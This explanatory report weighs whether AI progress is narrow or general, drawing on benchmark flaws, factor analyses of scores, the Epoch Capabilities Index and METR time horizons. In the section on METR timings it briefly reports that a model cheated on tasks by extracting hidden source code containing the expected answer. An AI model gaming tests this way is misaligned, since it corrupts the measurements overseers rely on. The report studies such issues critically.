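# Is AI progress narrow or general, and how can its broad impact be judged?

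## What narrow and general progress mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work for which people use their minds, such as playing chess, translating a letter or proving a theorem. AI progress is narrow when a system gets better at one kind of task but not others, and general when ability improves across many kinds of task together. For most of the field's history, its celebrated successes were narrow. In 2025 and 2026, language models, which are programs that read and write text, produced striking results in mathematics, programming and finding flaws in software. People who follow the field closely still disagree about whether these results are one advance or several that coincided, and about how much they will affect the economy as a whole.

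### AlphaGo and the language model

A narrow system is built for a single task or domain and cannot be used for others. The usual example is AlphaGo, the program with which the company DeepMind mastered the board game Go in 2016. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes it as superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) points out that AlphaGo's skill did not carry over even to similar games. The training method of a later DeepMind program, AlphaZero, worked for chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. However, AlphaZero had to play itself more than five million times, and nothing it learned about one game helped it with another.

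A language model takes in text and continues it, and a lot of work can be done that way. The same model can draft a contract, translate a letter, repair a spreadsheet formula and attempt a proof. It may do some of these badly, but nobody has to rebuild it for each task. According to *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), a list from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ChatGPT's breakthrough came when a model could hold a reasonably coherent conversation on almost any topic. AlphaGo, which was built to play Go, had no comparable ability.

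Generality comes in degrees. Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proposed a grid that rates AI systems by breadth and depth of ability. On depth, a system is competent if it matches the median skilled adult, expert at the 90th percentile, virtuoso at the 99th and superhuman when it beats everyone. Summaries of the grid place AlphaGo at different levels of depth (it is only a virtuoso in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025)), but always classify it as narrow. The grid's weakness is that it has only two categories of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this two-way split and instead use five levels, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are.

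Even a very broad system can be uneven. Researchers call AI's abilities jagged because they are far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others that people find about equally hard. Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, traces the word to a study that the management scholar Ethan Mollick co-wrote. She gives the example of the best models of autumn 2024, which correctly answered about half of a set of PhD-level questions that a web search does not settle, but struggled to see whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Those models are long out of date, but the pattern may last. *The Shape of AI*, from Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, raises the possibility that extremely capable systems will never quite cover the range of human tasks, partly because language models do not permanently remember what they learn on the job.

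### How developers make current models

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model a vast body of mostly human-written text and has it repeatedly predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more likely. The text covers nearly everything people write about, so the resulting ability is broad. Toner's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* describes pretraining as a kind of imitation, which naturally tends towards human-level performance.

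Reinforcement learning comes after a smaller step that teaches the model to follow instructions. This stage produced the "reasoning models" that OpenAI introduced with its o1 family in September 2024. The model gets a problem and writes out a chain of steps towards an answer, which a grader checks. The training program then makes similar chains more likely if the answer is right and less likely if it is wrong, and the cycle repeats at enormous scale.

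This scale requires automatic grading. With human graders, the model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay people to grade, and harder problems need graders who are scarcer and more expensive. So developers concentrated on checkable tasks, whose results a program can grade quickly and reliably. The program runs tests on code, and for mathematics it compares the final number with the correct answer or runs a proof checker.

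Whether a task's result is easy to check is separate from whether the task has a single right answer. Toner notes that whether a chemical reaction will yield a certain substance has a definite answer, but someone has to go into a laboratory to find it. A poem that must satisfy a list of formal constraints has no single right version, but a program can check the constraints instantly. Because its result is easier to check, the poem suits reinforcement learning better than the chemistry question does.

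This second stage revived the old worry about narrowness. During the 2010s, programs reached and passed human level at Go and various video games through trial and error against an automatic score, but they could do little else. If recent gains come largely from applying the same method to mathematics and code, because work in those fields is easy to grade automatically, the gains may not extend to fields that lack such grading. Toner says the outcome depends on two unknowns: how many other fields developers can grade automatically, and how much improvement in the graded fields carries over to the rest. In April 2025, Toner guessed that automatic grading would reach only a small share of what people want from AI, but that enough improvement would carry over for small, hand-picked sets of examples to cover much of the remainder.

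Many in the industry had hoped for more than that. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, from early 2026, explains that the hope was reasonable because teaching models to follow instructions had improved almost everything users asked of them. Over 2025 the new reasoning skill seemed to spread much less. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, still regards this as the best argument against expecting very general AI soon. An automatic grader could assess very little of a chief executive's work, because the job includes deciding what deserves attention, and the effects of a decision may take years to appear, if anyone can isolate them at all.

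### Three separate questions

As of December 2026, the best models have improved greatly but unevenly. This year AI solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Agents, which are models that take many steps on a computer without supervision, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Wiblin reported in July that the evaluation group METR no longer had tasks long enough to find the limit. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). That is a sixteenfold rise in about a year, but Fable 5.2 still fell short of a professional's standard on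 more than half of the projects.

Three different questions tend to run together when people argue over facts like these.

One is how broad AI's abilities are, meaning how wide a range of tasks a model can do today and how well it does them.

Scores in very different fields tend to rise together, and Epoch AI sets out two possible explanations. AI companies may work on each field separately, for instance by buying training data for each, and release the improvements together. Or there may be a general factor, an underlying ability that improves performance in every field. Either explanation could fit today's scores, but they lead to different forecasts. A field that no company pays to improve will fall behind if progress is piecemeal, but will improve anyway if there is a common cause.

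How much the economy uses these abilities depends as much on firms, habits, regulations and the rest of the production process as on the models. Epoch AI's polling in 2026 found that people who use AI for work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

Someone can easily say yes to breadth and no to absorption, believing that AI is very general but expecting university administration to look much the same in five years. An example that Toner uses to explain jaggedness shows how. A colleague at Georgetown University manages a research centre's finances full-time. The job involves using several awkward web portals and guidance documents, some of them out of date, knowing whom to ask for an exception, and staying on good terms with that person. A model that could read every document, fill in every form and write every email as well as the colleague does would still lack the information about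 which document is obsolete and who can approve what, because much of that exists only in people's heads and relationships. Toner suspects that even if a system were fitted to Georgetown, the next university would have to start again.

A narrow system could also have a broad impact. For example, a system that can only write software could still change an economy that depends on software.

### What a benchmark measures

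Most of the evidence about breadth comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers, because nobody has defined "mathematical ability" or "coding skill" as precisely as length. It cites a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, more than half of which relied on a contested definition of what they were supposed to measure, or had no definition. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) had already objected, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, that the field treated a few influential benchmarks as measures of general progress when they could not support such broad claims.

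SWE-bench Verified, for a time the best-known test of AI programming, had nearly every flaw a benchmark can have. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an earlier benchmark. It has 500 tasks, each based on a problem reported in one of twelve open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the project's code from before developers fixed it, and must change the code to solve the problem. A program then runs tests that the model has not seen, some of which failed on the old code and some of which passed. The model gets credit for a task only if every test passes.

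The choice of tasks limits what a high score can mean. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) trace the effect of selecting problems that a program can score. The benchmark's compilers kept only repairs that came with tests, and reviewers then threw out reports that were too vague, which left small, well-defined bugs. The reviewers judged that an experienced engineer could fix about 90% of them within an hour, and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. Brand and Denain conclude that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects. But a programmer's job also includes designing new features and working out what a vague request means.

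The score also depends on the surrounding software. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now carries the label "Flawed", reports that results improved significantly in February 2026, when Epoch AI upgraded the tools it gives to models on this benchmark.

By then the benchmark was close to saturation, the point at which the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer tells them apart. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI ran an audit to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test, and reported the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers examined 138 tasks that one of the company's models could not solve consistently in 64 tries, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests called a function by a name that the description never mentioned,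 so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another, the tests checked for fixes to three bugs, but the description covered only one.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty, and the audit did not examine 362 other tasks. Brand and Denain had estimated the error rate at 5 to 10%. If the faulty tasks really are close to impossible to solve honestly, a model with no inside knowledge would score at most about 84%, only a little above the best scores of the time.

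Models did have inside knowledge, though, because the projects are public and developers train on public code. OpenAI tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and every one could reproduce the original human repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. One of OpenAI's models had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly call for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of Django had introduced that setting. So faulty grading lowered scores while leaked answers raised them, and there is no good way to tell what the score would have been without either. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark in February 2026.

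Passing the automatic tests also does not mean that a repair is good enough to be accepted. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written repairs without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed human repairs that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, which indicates how much reviewers vary. Even after METR adjusted for this, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI repairs that passed the tests. Some did not fix the problem or broke other code, and others were just badly written. This is evidence against reading a score of 60% as "solves 60% of real problems". It does not show that the models were incapable of better, because METR gave them no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would. METR also notes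 that the newest model tested dates from 2025.

OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so at least a tenth of all the tasks must have been broken ones that the best model passed. It may have passed some of them because of the fault, since some tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix. AI companies know about such problems but still quote the scores. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, found notes about memorised tasks in the small print of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's launch announcements. Ganhotra adds that OpenAI has not released its verdicts on the individual tasks of either benchmark,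 so nobody outside the company can use them to recalculate the old scores on the sound tasks alone.

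## Whether benchmark scores share one general factor

A single benchmark can mislead, as SWE-bench Verified did, so researchers also analyse dozens of them together. They find that a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on most of the others, even in unrelated fields. Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern in people in 1904. Their scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain it (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). Psychologists still disagree about whether general intelligence is something real in the mind or just a convenient summary of test scores. AI researchers now use the same statistics, and they have a similar disagreement about what a general factor in benchmark scores represents.

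### One scale for many benchmarks

A score of 60% on a hard exam may be better than 80% on an easy one. Item response theory, which many modern IQ tests use, deals with this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A common version of its formula is:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

P(correct) is the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly, θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, and b is the question's difficulty on the same scale. The slope, a, is how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

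On a question with slope a = 1 and b = 0, a test-taker with ability 0 has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% at ability 1 and 88% at ability 2, so the first step up in ability adds 23 percentage points and the second only 15. If the slope were 2, the chance would already be 88% at ability 1, and the question would hardly distinguish between test-takers above ability 2.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale of model ability, applies this formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. A model's predicted score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.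 They then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores.

The method can compare models that have no useful test in common. GPT-2, from 2019, would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's much later o3 would probably get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. But models released between them took some of the easy tests and some of the hard ones, and their scores allow an indirect comparison of GPT-2 and o3.

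The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so Epoch AI has to choose a zero and a unit. It does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It rates only models with at least four benchmark scores.

Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot really capture what a model can do, and that they assumed it could for simplicity. The assumption works fairly well, since predictions based on it account for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

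### How closely the scores move together

Epoch AI sorted 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, then calculated rank correlations between them. A rank correlation compares the order in which two benchmarks place the same models, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

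Principal component analysis starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the difference between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what is left. If the benchmarks had nothing in common, no sum would capture much more than any other.

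In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance in scores. Its main weights are all positive and fairly similar, so it is close to a plain average of the benchmark scores. The second component is barely larger than random numbers would be expected to produce. It gives positive weight to tests in which an agent operates a computer or does office tasks, and negative weight to tests of vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, which explains the word "Claudiness" in the title, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

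### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI calls the common-cause explanation from the previous section a "deep" world, in which developers can only raise one underlying ability. It calls the piecemeal explanation a "contingent" world, in which customers want many unrelated abilities and developers pay to improve each one.

AlphaGo belonged to the contingent world, but early large language models seemed to belong to the deep one, because pretraining on loosely filtered web text was enough for them to beat specialised programs on many language tasks.

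Benchmark scores look the same whether progress comes from one general improvement or many narrow ones, because a correlation shows only that scores rise together, not why. Suppose a company has ten teams, each of which improves its model in one subject using methods that don't help in the other nine. If every team delivers a decent gain in time for each release, every release will beat the last in all ten subjects. The correlations will be close to 1, and the analysis will find one large component. A company with a single method for making models better at everything would produce the same table of scores.

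To tell the worlds apart, researchers need a subject that developers have not worked on. But outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training, so they cannot be sure which tests qualify. Tests that the best models fail also attract more attention than tests they pass, which would make AI look less general than it is. Epoch AI has a benchmark that comes close to qualifying, made of puzzles from a game whose name it keeps secret. Models have got better at these puzzles even though developers probably never trained on the game.

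The Claude component, by contrast, gives some support to the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agents that write code, and its models of that period were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence and gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data. That spending is also ambiguous, since a company might buy data for one industry and find that it helps with ten others. Training experiments, covered in a later section, test the question more directly.

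Psychology offers an explanation between these two extremes. Krakauer describes a theory that Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916, in which scores correlate because different tests draw on overlapping sets of processes, so no single general ability needs to exist. For a language model, these processes might include following a long document, keeping track of intermediate results and noticing a mistake, which would all be useful in law, physics and programming. Epoch AI suggests one such candidate, the length of text over which a model can reason coherently. Such overlap would explain both the large first component and the specialities left over after it.

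In the contingent world, progress can stay broad for as long as developers can afford to work on everything. If money ran short, they would have to choose which abilities to improve, and progress would narrow.

### Release dates, missing scores and model size

Models released years apart score differently on almost any test, which inflates the correlations between benchmarks. METR's measurements, for example, cover models from 2019 to 2025, and on nearly any other test the 2019 model would score at the bottom and the 2025 model near the top. The quality of phone cameras would likewise correlate with the range of electric cars, because both have improved over time.

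Krakauer removed the time trend from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and every correlation between benchmarks stayed positive. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) made a similar adjustment to 96 entries on 12 benchmarks from a July 2026 leaderboard. Some entries were the same model at different reasoning settings. Adjusting for release date reduced the largest factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of that drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

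Release dates probably explain some of the general factor, but a large factor remains after adjusting for them. This still does not favour the deep explanation, because developers that release models in the same month have very different budgets, and the richest can buy improvements in every subject. Zhu points out that the adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models are better.

Missing scores are another weakness of Epoch AI's component analysis. Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average from the five models whose known scores were most similar. This assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks also have similar scores on the rest, which is close to what the analysis was meant to test. However, Krakauer and Zhu used only entries with complete scores and still found one dominant factor, so the filled gaps cannot fully explain that result.

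Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, concludes that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models that anyone can download on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles. The average correlation between the sets was 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after an adjustment for model size. A standard analysis produced one factor with 72% of the shared variance, and larger models scored higher on it. When Kearns used a statistical model that included size and assumed an S-shaped relationship between ability and score, that factor was replaced by three, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

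The thesis's own results count against this. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and it split in almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so changing the curve was enough to break up the big factor. Kearns's full model predicted scores on left-out puzzles somewhat better than an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

If making a model bigger improves it in every subject, then size is a cause of general ability, which largely fits the deep explanation. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined how more than 4,000 open models answered individual questions. They preferred a description with one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose reliably with size, while most of the separate factors hardly changed. Training models to follow instructions had a more specific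 effect, greatly raising the factor for a test of instruction-following and seemingly lowering the one for a test of looser, story-based reasoning.

Size therefore seems to affect these models as it would in the deep world, while later training seems to affect them as it would in the contingent world. But many of the 4,000 entries are modified copies of a few base models, so they provide much less independent evidence than 4,000 separate models would, although Hardy and colleagues partly adjust for this. The data also leave out the strongest commercial models, whose developers spend the most on later training.

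### How many factors there are

Published counts of the factors underlying benchmark scores differ widely. Zhu reports that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 29 models, while Maimon and colleagues found eight in 60 models. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, identified a general factor in 591 models. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the differences to changes in which models researchers test and to collections of benchmarks too narrow to represent the full range of tasks.

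The number of factors also depends on the rule used to count them. Parallel analysis, one of the stricter rules, keeps a factor only if it is larger than the factors found in random tables of the same shape. Even so, it kept one factor in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covered 156 models and 10 benchmarks, but allowed up to three in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026). The largest factor explained 75% of the variance in the first paper and almost 70% in the second. Much of the disagreement is about how many of the smaller factors are real.

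Small factors can still help predict scores. Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid professional work or many-step tasks with software tools. Zhu hid each in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the others explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors did better only with the prediction methods that worked best overall, and did worse than the average with others. Zhu also used parallel analysis and found no separate factor for the work-like benchmarks. Models rank mostly the same on tests designed to resemble jobs as on academic tests, though neither kind of test measures performance in an actual job.

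### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer's title refers to a claim that the general factor peaked and then declined as developers began to specialise. The first component explained 92% of the variance on five benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those from April to September 2024. After reasoning models arrived, it explained 64% on a set of four benchmarks.

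The last figure is based on four models, too few for any significance test, as Krakauer acknowledges. The earlier two are based on seven models each, and a single unusual model can noticeably change the result of such a small analysis. Saturation could also produce a decline. Once most models get nearly everything right on a school arithmetic test, the remaining differences in their scores are largely noise, which does not correlate with scores on other tests.

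After subtracting the general component, Krakauer finds that the ten remaining correlations average −0.24 and that seven are negative, and interprets this as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another. Most of this negative correlation comes from the arithmetic of the subtraction. The general component is nearly a plain average of the five benchmarks, so what remains is roughly how far each of a model's scores lies above or below that model's own average. Those five differences must add up to about zero, so if the benchmarks have similar spread, the average correlation will be close to −0.25 whatever the models are like.

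The pattern among the pairs carries some information, since competition mathematics still correlates with PhD-level science after the subtraction, and school arithmetic with short programming tasks. But no test in the paper confirmed a second factor, while the first was statistically significant in all seven analyses that had enough models to check. The evidence for a strong general factor up to late 2024 is much better than the evidence that it has weakened since.

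### People on the same scale

All of these studies compare models with each other. A general factor among models means that the same models tend to score higher across benchmarks, which can happen even if each model's abilities are very uneven. If every model were excellent at chemistry and poor at visual puzzles, the same models could still lead in both.

Most people do almost perfectly on certain abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on PhD-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single scale can rank people and models correctly on both tests. A four-axis version of the ECI from late summer 2026 therefore scores each test-taker on four abilities. It includes nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts.

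On its axis for scientific knowledge, the best models are probably above every human group. This reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science, since even skilled generalists score 22% on one set of four-option questions, slightly worse than guessing. On tasks for agents, the best models had roughly matched skilled generalists by the end of August. On abstract puzzles, they were probably ahead of average people but still behind experts. The fourth axis provides no evidence about current models because it consists mainly of old question-answering tests that nobody has run on them.

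The four-axis version does not establish that AI ability has four dimensions. Only 6% of its table of scores is filled in, and repeated runs of the fitting program at first produced different axes. The runs agreed only after the program's builders assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the one before. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below average people on the puzzles. The four-axis version predicts left-out scores far better than a single scale does, but that comparison includes the human groups. It is therefore good evidence that people and models do not share one scale, but much weaker evidence that describing models alone takes four axes.

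### What a point on the scale means

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on AI measurement, disputes this. If three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on a benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1, a logistic curve puts their abilities at −1, 0 and 2, making the second gap twice the first. But that ratio depends on the choice of a logistic curve, and other curves can fit benchmark scores about as well. If the curves relating ability to score have different shapes on different benchmarks, the data can show which model is better but not by how much.

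The essay makes a comparison with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because the scale's designers defined it that way. Nobody has shown that the two steps are equal amounts of intelligence. Measuring AI is harder still because people design new benchmarks to separate the latest models. The essay estimates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about one and a half times as steep as older ones. The ECI's formula allows for different slopes, but it can separate faster progress from sharper tests only by relying on the assumed curve. This matters for the ECI's apparent acceleration, which the next section examines.

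A scale with natural units does not solve the problem. METR's time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It is in minutes and has a true zero. The essay gives 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. If minutes measured ability directly, that update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is a little over one doubling in a long series of doublings. The time horizon seems to grow ever faster while the ECI climbs steadily, yet Ho and colleagues found that ECI-style scores account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The two graphs come from different sets of tests, but they look different mainly because of the choice of vertical axis.

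Epoch AI hopes someone may eventually link the index to an economic quantity, such as the revenue an extra point brings in. This would give points a meaning outside the tests.

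## How fast different domains improve

Benchmark scores in different fields rise together, but not necessarily at the same speed. If every new model were much better than the last at programming and only slightly better at operating a spreadsheet, the models would still rank in the same order on both, so their rank correlation would be perfect. To compare speeds, researchers need a unit that means roughly the same thing in each field, which percentage scores do not provide. The best-known attempt is METR's time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it.

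### From human timings to the 50% point

METR introduced the measure in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A later version has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. To time the tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions as the AI and work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would raise an ordinary average. For attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

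Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that people typically make about four attempts at each task. METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

The AI then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

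Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the horizon. The slope, β, is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%.

The slope averages roughly 0.6 on METR's original tasks. At that slope, a model with a two-hour horizon has a 65% chance on a one-hour task and a 35% chance on a four-hour task. It reaches an 80% chance only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. The 24-minute figure is more relevant to anyone who has to rely on the result.

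A horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of similar length, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one.

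The people METR times also know nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer about two hours. An employee who knows the code might finish it much faster. The tasks are also cleaner than most paid work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the whole result was scored instead of relying on an automatic test. A model with an eight-hour horizon may therefore not be able to do an employee's day of work, even in software.

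### Disputes about the curve and the timings

Nobody derived the logistic curve from how AI systems actually fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, calls it a convenient form and tries another. The alternative assumes that the chance of success decays exponentially with human time, as it would if the AI ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work. The two approaches ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar magnitude. However, they part ways far from the 50% point, as a model with a two-hour horizon shows:

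| Human time for the task | Success on a logistic curve (slope 0.6) | Success with a constant risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 16 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

A model's time horizon is a fairly safe summary of how it performs on tasks near that length, but a poor guide to how it will perform on tasks eight times longer.

Nguyen and Fithian object to a different assumption, that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models using a flexible curve instead of a straight line, and the curve better predicted results left out of the fitting. It is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours,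 although both are tenfold increases.

The flat stretch matters more for the history of the trend than for its recent course, because the curve is close to straight above 30 minutes. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and the best models had reached about 100 minutes by mid-2025, so the models in between crossed the flat stretch. During the same period, METR saw the doubling time shorten from seven months to perhaps four. Some of that speed-up may have come from the flat stretch rather than from faster improvement. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

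The human timings are another source of error. METR treats each one as exact, even though it may come from only a few people and leaves out those who failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty through the whole calculation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected because multiplying all the human times by the same number scales every model's horizon equally and doesn't change the growth rate.

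An error that grew with task length would distort the measured growth rate, and ErnestScribbler describes a possible one that the public data can't rule out. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, they would have finished those tasks faster than the people who did the easy ones. The recorded times for the hardest tasks would then be too short, and horizons would have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

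METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and again found a long-run doubling time of 196 days, which it rounds up to seven months. This is weaker confirmation than a full retest would have given, because METR reused its original estimates for the oldest models. By May it had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. In June the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

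### Nine benchmarks in July 2025

All of this concerns software and closely related work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, examined whether other domains follow the same trend. It used nine existing benchmarks that had published scores and for which METR could estimate human times. Many of the scores were a single percentage for the whole benchmark, so METR assumed the slope of 0.6 from its own tasks and calculated the horizon that would produce that percentage. Some of the human times were rough. For a mock AIME, an American school mathematics competition, a METR researcher estimated how long each question should take, based partly on having sat the exam four times.

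The best models then had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes in software, science questions and contest mathematics, with doubling times of two to six months. Software was in the middle of this group, so its growth was not peculiar to METR's own tasks.

Computer use, in which an agent operates websites and ordinary desktop programs, had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Inaccurate clicks may partly explain the shorter horizons, since they accounted for 75% of the failures examined on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. But agents did just as badly on WebArena, which gives them the text and structure of a web page, so clicking cannot be the whole explanation.

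The method did not work for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that gradual decline gives a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, but this does not show extraordinary ability, because a question about a long film may depend on two short moments and a person could skip the rest. A time horizon only makes sense where tasks that take people longer are also harder for the AI.

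METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential. The choice of domains makes that result more likely, though, because benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. METR also suspects that people tend to build benchmarks in areas where progress is about to happen. It notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, rely on skills that these benchmarks mostly don't test.

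### Constant and widening gaps

Whether a lagging domain matters for long depends on its growth rate more than on how far behind it starts. The rates below are METR's latest for software and related tasks, its original estimate for 2019 to 2025, and its estimate for Tesla's self-driving software:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | about 1,000-fold |
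| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 35-fold |
| 20 months | 1.5-fold | 3.5-fold |

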